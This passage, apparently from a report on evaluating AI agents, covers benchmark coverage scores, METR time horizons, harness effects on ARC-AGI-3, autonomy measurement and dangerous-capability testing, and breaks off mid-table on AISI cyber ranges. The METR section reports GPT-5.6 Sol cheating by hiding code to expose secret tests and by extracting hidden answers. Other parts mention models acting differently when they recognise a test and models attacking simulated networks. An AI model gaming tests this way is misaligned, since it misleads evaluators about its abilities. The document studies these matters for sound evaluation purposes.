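Here t is the threshold and n is the number of tasks. The weight wᵢ is the importance of task i, and the weights add to 1. The term cᵢ(t) equals 1 if the system's performance on task i is at least t, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the score is the fraction of tasks that the system passes.

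Suppose a company is choosing between two agents and has tested both in ten domains of office work. The figures are invented, and each is an agent's percentile among skilled adults.

| Domain | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 60 | 95 |
| Contract review | 55 | 93 |
| Customer email | 92 | 70 |
| Data analysis | 65 | 96 |
| Tax returns | 30 | 91 |
| Programming | 70 | 40 |
| Scheduling | 75 | 45 |
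| Translation | 80 | 30 |
| Travel booking | 60 | 35 |
| Price negotiation | 23 | 15 |

With equal weights and a threshold at the 50th percentile, A covers eight domains and B covers five, so A scores 80% and B 50%. At the 90th percentile, A covers only customer email while B covers four domains, so A scores 10% and B 40%. The agents tie at thresholds from 61 to 65, and B is ahead from 66 to 96. The 50th percentile might be good enough for drafts that a person will check, but unchecked work needs a higher threshold.

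An average would hide these differences. A's and B's ten percentiles both average 61, although B is much better at tax returns and much worse at translation.

The weights matter as much as the threshold. For an accountancy firm, tax returns might be 55% of the work and the other nine domains 5% each. B then leads by 75% to 40% at the 50th percentile and by 70% to 5% at the 90th. For a company that spends 55% of its time on customer email and 5% on each of the other domains, A leads by 90% to 75% at the 50th percentile and by 55% to 20% at the 90th. An equal-weight score from a vendor would be a poor guide for either company. Weights can also reflect how much harm a failure would do, because a mistake on a task that comes up once a year may be the most damaging.

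Under a coverage score, an agent just below the threshold gets the same zero as one that fails completely, and chance can decide a close result. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a coverage measure that requires a clear margin. For each family of tasks, a tester divides the agent's average lead over a group of experts by the standard error of that lead, and counts the family only if the result reaches a set value. The paper suggests 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence.

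Suppose an agent leads by 4 points on average in a task family, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 12. With 16 tasks, the standard error is 12/√16 = 3 and the margin is 4/3 = 1.3, so the family doesn't count. With 64 tasks, the standard error is 1.5 and the margin is 4/1.5 = 2.7, so it does. The agent can gain coverage just because the tester ran more tasks. A useful report would include the number of tasks and the margin for each family, as well as the final share of families that count.

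### Scores for cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to choose the tasks by starting from the abilities that make up human intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities.

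| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total is close to a coverage score, with a well-educated adult's performance as the threshold. The speed category, for example, has ten tests worth one point each. GPT-5 gets points for reading, writing and simple calculation, and none for the other seven, which include reaction time and moving a pointer.

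In August 2026, the project site run by Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so the totals don't show how systems now on sale would perform. The scores for separate abilities are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 would score 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone, but 27% on the three kinds of memory alone. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that a total could mislead. A system could total 90% with a score of zero for memory storage and have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

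Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths compensate for its weaknesses. A model that can't store new memories may seem to remember a project because its scaffold puts the project's entire history into every request. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. This criticism is too harsh for some deployments, because an invoice agent with a good supplier database doesn't need to remember suppliers. It is more convincing for long projects, where they expect long inputs to stop working as a substitute for memory once a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

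Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework that shares three of its authors with the 2023 levels, also divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which includes producing text and taking actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
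- executive functions such as planning

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic ones.

Burnell and colleagues propose that testers give an AI system a wide set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Testers can then work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. Because a system's results can vary widely between attempts at the same task, testers should also report how uncertain each estimate is.

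The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. This standard is much easier to meet than that of Morris and colleagues, who use skilled adults. Most adults have never kept a company's books, so an agent could beat the median adult at bookkeeping and still be worse than almost every bookkeeper. Anyone quoting a percentile therefore has to specify the comparison group.

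So far, the framework is a plan for measurement. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They add that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. A system that can't plan will probably struggle with long tasks, but nobody can yet predict a deployment's success rate from a cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues consider testing on the actual workflow "absolutely critical" before deployment in a specific context.

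### Tasks from real occupations

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to such a test because professionals supply its tasks from their own work. Each task ends in a product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals compare the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The share of comparisons in which the AI does at least as well is a kind of coverage score, with an experienced professional's work as the threshold.

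Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, publishes results on a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led it with an Elo rating of 1785. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons. Under the usual formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between them.

An Elo rating is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't measure coverage. If every model produced unusable spreadsheets, one of them would still have the highest rating. A deployer needs to know how often a professional would accept the work, preferably by occupation. A very good result on financial analysts' work would be weak evidence of how well an agent answers tenants' complaints.

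### Leaked questions and unfamiliar games

A model may also do well on a test because its training data contained the questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have leaked, and a model passes all 30 but only 60% of the rest. It will score 72%, which is 12 points higher than its score on the tasks it hasn't seen.

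Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones to see whether the score falls. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets and independent checks of both the tasks and the results. A company can similarly test a model on its own unpublished records. If last month's invoices have never been online, a model is unlikely to have trained on them.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well an agent handles new situations. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to explore each game, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions. These skills are close to the ability to learn new tasks, which Morris and colleagues consider essential to generality.

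Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen very fast. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with another, in results published the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

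### How much the harness contributes

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can carry from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work instead of reconstructing it. The run on the Standard harness scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, while the run on the Provider Adapter harness scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000.

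OpenAI had already seen the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction.

The harness can matter more than how much a model reasons before it acts. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's result came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still a large improvement over Sol.

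Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. A vendor's claim about its own product deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements, but this one supports the same conclusion.

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because testing the model alone would not represent how the system performs when deployed. They admit this is awkward, since it's a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Including tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Human participants should at least have the same tools.

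A company choosing between base models should compare their scores on the same harness. To predict how its own agent will perform, it should test the agent in the scaffold it plans to deploy, because a score of 99.9% with retained reasoning may not carry over to a scaffold that discards the reasoning after each step. A low score on a simple harness is weak evidence of a model's limits, because another developer may build a better harness.

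### Judging a task that nobody tested

Suppose the invoice company lists every kind of office task it expects to give an agent, picks 40 at random and finds that the agent passes 36. Its estimated coverage is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 96%. That 90% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the agent can do another kind of task picked at random from the list. The estimate doesn't apply to tasks missing from the list. If the staff had chosen the 40 tasks that were easiest to test, it wouldn't apply to the rest of the list either.

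No list can include every use, so Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. Once a system passes most of a broad benchmark, including the new tasks, they would accept its level of generality for practical purposes. Some failures might remain undiscovered, but they would eventually be so specialised or atypical as to be "practically irrelevant".

This is reasonable for assigning a level but risky for deciding what to let an agent do. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month will meet a one-in-5,000 case about twice a month, and a rare case can be very expensive. For example, an unusual request to change a supplier's bank details may be the start of a fraud.

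Results on a tested task can justify a prediction about a similar task if the new one needs the same skills, tools and kinds of information. An agent that reliably pays German invoices in euros will probably manage Austrian ones. It may not manage invoices in a currency that its accounting software handles differently, even if a clerk would hardly notice the change. Tasks that look similar can differ more for a model than for a person, as the performance gap between questions about American and Ethiopian culture showed.

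A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that an agent can work out an unfamiliar task. But the benchmark uses games, where the agent can try an action just to see what happens. If it experiments the same way with a bank account, it may move real money. The score is therefore a better reason to let the agent practise on a copy of the accounting system than to let it learn on the real one.

An agent doesn't need to be able to do every task if it asks for help with the ones it can't do. Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help among the abilities an AGI benchmark should test. A company can test this by giving the agent some tasks it can't do, such as paying an invoice with no account number, and counting how often it stops and asks. An agent that covers 80% of tasks and hands over the other 20% may be a better choice than one that covers 90% and guesses at the rest.

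For a new kind of task, the company can have the agent prepare the work and a clerk check it before anything goes out. If the clerk records each correction, the company will soon have test results for that task too.

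## How long and how reliably agents work alone, in tests and in use

A coverage score counts the kinds of task an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how long a job the agent can finish without help, or whether it will repeat a job properly after doing it properly once. A company that wants to leave its invoice agent running overnight needs to know both. Researchers have several ways to test these, and AI companies have begun to publish records of how long people leave agents alone.

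### How a time horizon works

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation now calculates it:

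1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take two, four and eight hours, the length is four hours.
2. It puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the task's length.
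4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who do them have about five years of experience on average, but they are new to the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

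A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a five-hour task in an hour. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same logic, an agent that processes 300 invoices overnight is doing a task of a few minutes 300 times. The company that owns it needs a very low error rate on short tasks and has little use for a long time horizon.

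### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

METR's late-2025 estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models have long since passed these figures, but they make a good example because two points are enough to reconstruct the whole curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon (289 minutes), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives 80% at 27 minutes if (27/289)ᵏ equals 1/4, which makes k about 0.585. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, (480/289)^0.585 is about 1.35, so the chance of success is 1/2.35, or about 43%.

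| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It is 80% for a 27-minute task and 43% for an eight-hour one, which is almost 18 times as long. This also makes high reliability hard to achieve, because raising the success rate from 50% to 80% means cutting the task to less than a tenth of its length.

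The seven-second figure should not be taken literally, because it comes from the assumed shape of the curve and has almost no evidence behind it. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. If a bug made two tasks in every hundred impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%. Still, a time horizon of nearly five hours should not reassure a company that can accept only one wrong payment in 10,000.

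The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of similar length, and an agent may be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR examined its results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency helps a deployer, who can find many of the reliable tasks by running each one several times.

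### Later measurements

In January, METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. With the new set, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, and the confidence interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729, still from under three hours to over twelve. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. Time horizons are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of tasks.

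The growth rate depends on the tasks too. The original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024, they had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. All these estimates show rapid growth, but a forecast several years ahead will depend heavily on which one it uses.

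In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, gives its 80% horizon as about four hours. At the same time, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, so the other lengths are estimates. Once a model passes nearly every task, the curve has few failures to fit, and the result depends on a handful of the longest tasks.

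METR has since put more weight on other kinds of test. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days. One was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

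The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

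The contrast matters for deployment because a computer can check the answers to most of the tasks used to measure time horizons. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. A model that can write a payment system in an afternoon may therefore judge poorly whether a company needs one.

### When the model cheats

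In June 2026, METR also tried to measure a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It got estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours on the same tasks, depending on how it scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold.

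The way a tester scores cheating can change a model's success rate substantially. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in three runs, failing honestly in four, and cheating to get the right answer in three. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 60% if the tester counts it as success, and 43% (three of seven) if the tester discards the runs with cheating.

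When the curve of success rate against task length is shallow, a given difference in success rate produces a larger difference in time horizon. Raising the success rate from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 3.5. If the odds rose that much on every task and the curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's, the time horizon would become about 8.5 times as long.

For a customer who wants to know whether an agent can do a job, cheating should count as failure, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is worthless. But counting it this way gives the lowest score, which can hide a dangerous ability. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes skill, and the same skill could help an agent get past the controls on a company's network. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on its honest runs,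 which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

The best report would give the results under each method and the rate of cheating. METR adds that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in a customer's product. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on Sol, which is a reason for some caution about what the post leaves out, though what it includes is unflattering.

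### Success rates in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and results that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best data on how agents perform outside benchmarks. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks for OpenAI's own staff. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

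These are large gains in seven months, but results vary a great deal by the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% of the time at launching it and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. All three jobs are in the same field at the same company, yet a single time horizon for "AI research" would overstate agents' ability at some of them and understate it at others.

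Naam argues that such records discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend to the newest models are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

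Part of this gap comes from how each side measures a task. Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A task that counts as two hours for METR could therefore count as 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Even a tenfold correction would leave a threefold or fourfold gap, and messiness is a good explanation for much of what remains.

The figures also fit the shallow curve from METR's tests quite well. If a curve with Claude Opus 4.5's slope passes through 46% at 2.8 hours, the middle of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale, it predicts 36% success in the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range, where OpenAI found 35%. The curve reaches 80% only for tasks of about 12 minutes, which is close to Naam's estimate. This rough calculation suggests that the same shallow curve can account for both 46% success on two-to-four-hour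 tasks and unreliable results on much shorter ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. One small research institute is a narrow sample, but the result is a reason not to treat a top ranking as a qualification for a job.

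### Consistency, robustness and predictability

An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. Suppose two agents each pass 80% of their test runs on ten types of invoice. The first always handles eight types correctly and always gets the other two wrong. The second has an 80% chance of success on every type, so its chance of handling any given type correctly five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A company can use the first agent for the eight types it handles correctly and give the other two to a clerk. It can't divide the work this way with the second agent, which might fail on any invoice.

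Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow ideas from safety-critical engineering to measure such differences. They propose twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when conditions change, for example when a tool fails or the user words the request differently.
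- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. If it claims to be 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right.
- Safety is how harmful its failures are.

Researchers tested 14 models on two benchmarks, one with questions for a general assistant and one that simulates customer service. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. The agents kept working fairly well when there were technical faults, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could change the result.

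Sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness in a deployed agent because the developer can't control how customers phrase their requests. A tester who runs every task with one carefully written prompt will miss it. The findings date from early 2026, so they don't establish how reliable models from later that year are, but they are a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

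Predictability may be the most valuable of these properties for a company that plans to keep some human oversight. If the invoice agent marks nearly all of its mistakes as doubtful, a clerk has only a short list to check, but if it reports the same confidence for every invoice, the clerk has to check all of them or none.

### How much help an agent needs

Evaluators normally measure time horizons and success rates with agents working alone, but a little help from a user may turn failure into success. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which grades autonomy by the user's role, therefore proposes an "assisted evaluation" that measures the least help an agent needs to reach a performance threshold.

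In the first round, the agent works without help. If it reaches T, it counts as fully autonomous, or L5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with a user (a person or another AI system) who can approve or refuse actions, as at L4. In later rounds, the user also gives advice, then shares the work and finally directs it. The user records every contribution, and when the agent reaches T, the tester uses that record to decide its level.

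Suppose the invoice company tries this with 50 difficult invoices:

| User's involvement | Invoices handled correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 82% |
| Approves or refuses actions | 46 | 92% |
| Also gives advice when asked | 49 | 98% |

These figures are invented. With the threshold T at 95%, the agent needs a user who gives advice, so it is at L3. The same agent is at L4 with T at 90% and at L5 with T at 80%. Readers therefore need to know the threshold to interpret a level from an assisted evaluation.

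The procedure can take a long time, because an agent at the lowest level has to repeat everything five times. A tester can save time by starting at the expected level and then adding or removing help. The tester should also choose a user like the people who will use the agent after deployment, because an expert who steers it away from every mistake will make it look better than a distracted clerk would.

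The resulting level can reflect either the agent's competence or its developer's design. A developer could require an agent that handles every invoice correctly to wait for a signature before each payment. The agent would fail the first round, because nobody is there to sign, but pass with a user who only clicks "approve". The record of the user's contributions is more informative than the level because it shows whether the user corrected the agent's work or only approved it.

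The developer could use the results in an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body would check the case with private tests and issue a certificate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

### Reading autonomy from code

A reviewer can learn something about an agent's autonomy without running it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspecting the code that connects a model to its tools and controls its loop. The reviewer scores the code on two broad attributes: the impact the agent can have and the oversight people have over it. The paper demonstrates the method on applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's software framework for agents.

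Some important facts are easy to find this way. In AutoGen, for example, one setting let a developer choose whether the program asked for a person's input at every turn, only when it was about to finish, or never. A reviewer of the invoice agent could look for the function that sends payments and check whether the code blocks any above 500 euros. The model can exceed a limit that appears only in its instructions, but not one that the payment function enforces.

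Inspecting an agent's code avoids the risk of the agent doing harm during a test, and one reviewer can compare many agents in the time it would take to test a few. Inspection works best for finding out what the software permits, which a test can easily miss. For example, an agent may complete 1,000 test runs without touching the payroll even though nothing in the code prevents it.

Inspecting an agent's code can't show how the agent and its user will behave. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes this criticism and accepts inspection only as a preliminary step. Code that lets the agent ask for help doesn't show whether it will ask at the right moment. The code for an approval screen is the same whether the user reads each request or clicks through all of them. Code also doesn't show how competent the model is, since a developer can replace a weak model with a strong one by changing a single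 line.

### How people use agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses two datasets to examine how independently agents work in practice. One came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company could follow whole sessions. The other was a sample of nearly a million tool calls (individual requests to use a tool) from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

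Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it stopped because it had finished, had a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

The increase was fairly smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause, and that users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. This is plausible, but the data can't separate these explanations. A company could also see longer turns because its agent had become slower.

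New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These findings are compatible, because someone who has stopped approving every action can still watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people oversee agents rather than a loss of oversight. That is probably true of many programmers, who can read the code and undo a bad edit, but it is less convincing for sessions that nobody watches. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience changed them.

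Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Asking is a useful safeguard if the agent asks about the right things.

Nearly half of the tool calls by customers' agents were for software engineering. Anthropic estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% had some human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that amounts to 8,000 in every million calls, and a single payment to a criminal can matter more than thousands of file searches.

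The study has large blind spots:

- It covers one company's models, and programming is unusually easy to check and undo.
- For customers' agents, Anthropic saw separate tool calls and couldn't join them into sessions, so it couldn't tell how long those agents worked alone.
- Claude itself classified the calls by risk and human involvement, based on what appeared in each request. A system's instructions might mention a human reviewer who never looks at the results, or omit one who checks everything.
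- Some alarming calls may have come from tests, not real use.

The data also end in early 2026, and OpenAI's figures for its own researchers suggest that habits can change quickly. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Spending doesn't measure autonomy, because one long unsupervised run can cost as much as many short supervised ones. But an organisation that relies on a study of last winter's users may badly underestimate how much its own staff now delegate.

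### Which evidence a release decision needs

Time horizons from tests can't be compared directly with how long agents run in use, because a time horizon measures how long a person would take to do the work, while a turn's length measures how long the agent takes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted around 45 minutes. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would do nearly four hours' worth of human work in that time, so the difference doesn't show that people give agents far less autonomy than they could handle. The median turn length of 45 seconds is no better as a measure of trust, since many requests are small.

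A developer deciding whether to release an agent should rely mainly on tests of what it can do with as little supervision as possible. Before a release, the only records of use come from the developer's own staff and perhaps a few selected customers, who are likely to be more expert than the public. Those records also depend on how cautious the users were, and the developer can't count on that caution to last. If a customer can turn off approvals with one setting, the developer has to know what the agent does without them. The tests should include a good scaffold and a cooperative user, because some customers will supply both.

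A company that already uses an agent and is thinking of giving it more freedom has better evidence in its own records than in any time horizon, because the records cover its own tasks, tools and staff. It has to count the mistakes that staff corrected as well as those that got through. Suppose the invoice agent has drafted 2,000 payments and no money has gone to the wrong account, but a clerk corrected 20 of the drafts before they went out. The agent's error rate was 1%, and without the clerk the company would have made 20 wrong payments.

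## Results of earlier dangerous-capability and alignment tests

A clerk's corrections show how often an invoice agent gets a payment wrong, but not whether the model inside it could break into the payroll system, or would try to if that were the quickest way to finish a task. Few companies can test for this themselves, but the model's developer and outside testers often have. The company then has to work out what their results on the model imply about its own agent.

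*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides such tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model could do, and the paper lists nine abilities to look for, including attacking computer systems, deceiving people, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself. Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down.

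To combine the two kinds of test, Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it acts against its developer's intentions. Anyone who deploys such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment tests. The rule makes sense because less proof of good behaviour is needed for a model that can't do much damage.

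Developers can use the results to make decisions about training, deployment and security. A worrying result can justify delaying or pausing training, or training a smaller model. It can lead the developer to withhold the model, add safeguards or widen access gradually. The results also determine how tightly the developer should isolate the model and guard its weights. Shevlane and colleagues would apply much of this to the developer's internal use of the model too.

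These tests cover "extreme" harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They leave out harm from models that do important work incompetently, so passing them is no evidence that an agent will do its work correctly, such as paying the right supplier.

### The argument from a test to an agent

Suppose a developer reports that its model never made an unauthorised payment in 1,000 trials, and the invoice company wants to conclude that its own agent will leave the payroll alone. The conclusion depends on four premises:

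1. The testers used good enough prompts, tools and budgets to bring out whatever the model can do or tends to do. Researchers call this elicitation.
2. The agent runs on the same model that the testers examined.
3. The agent's affordances are comparable to those in the test.
4. The model didn't behave differently because it recognised a test.

A positive result needs less support than a negative one. If a model broke into a simulated network, the elicitation was evidently good enough to reveal the capability, and better elicitation could only have made it look more capable. If the model failed, the tester may have stopped too early or given it poor tools.

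Even if all four premises hold, a model that sometimes misbehaves can pass a test by chance. If a model misbehaves at a rate p, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that processes 300 invoices a night would still misbehave almost once a night on average. This estimate is pessimistic, because a good alignment test puts a temptation in every trial and most invoices contain none.

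### Elicitation and AISI's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network was weakly defended, and AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

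In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder cyber range called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems and no planted way in. The model had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no login details or method.

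| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
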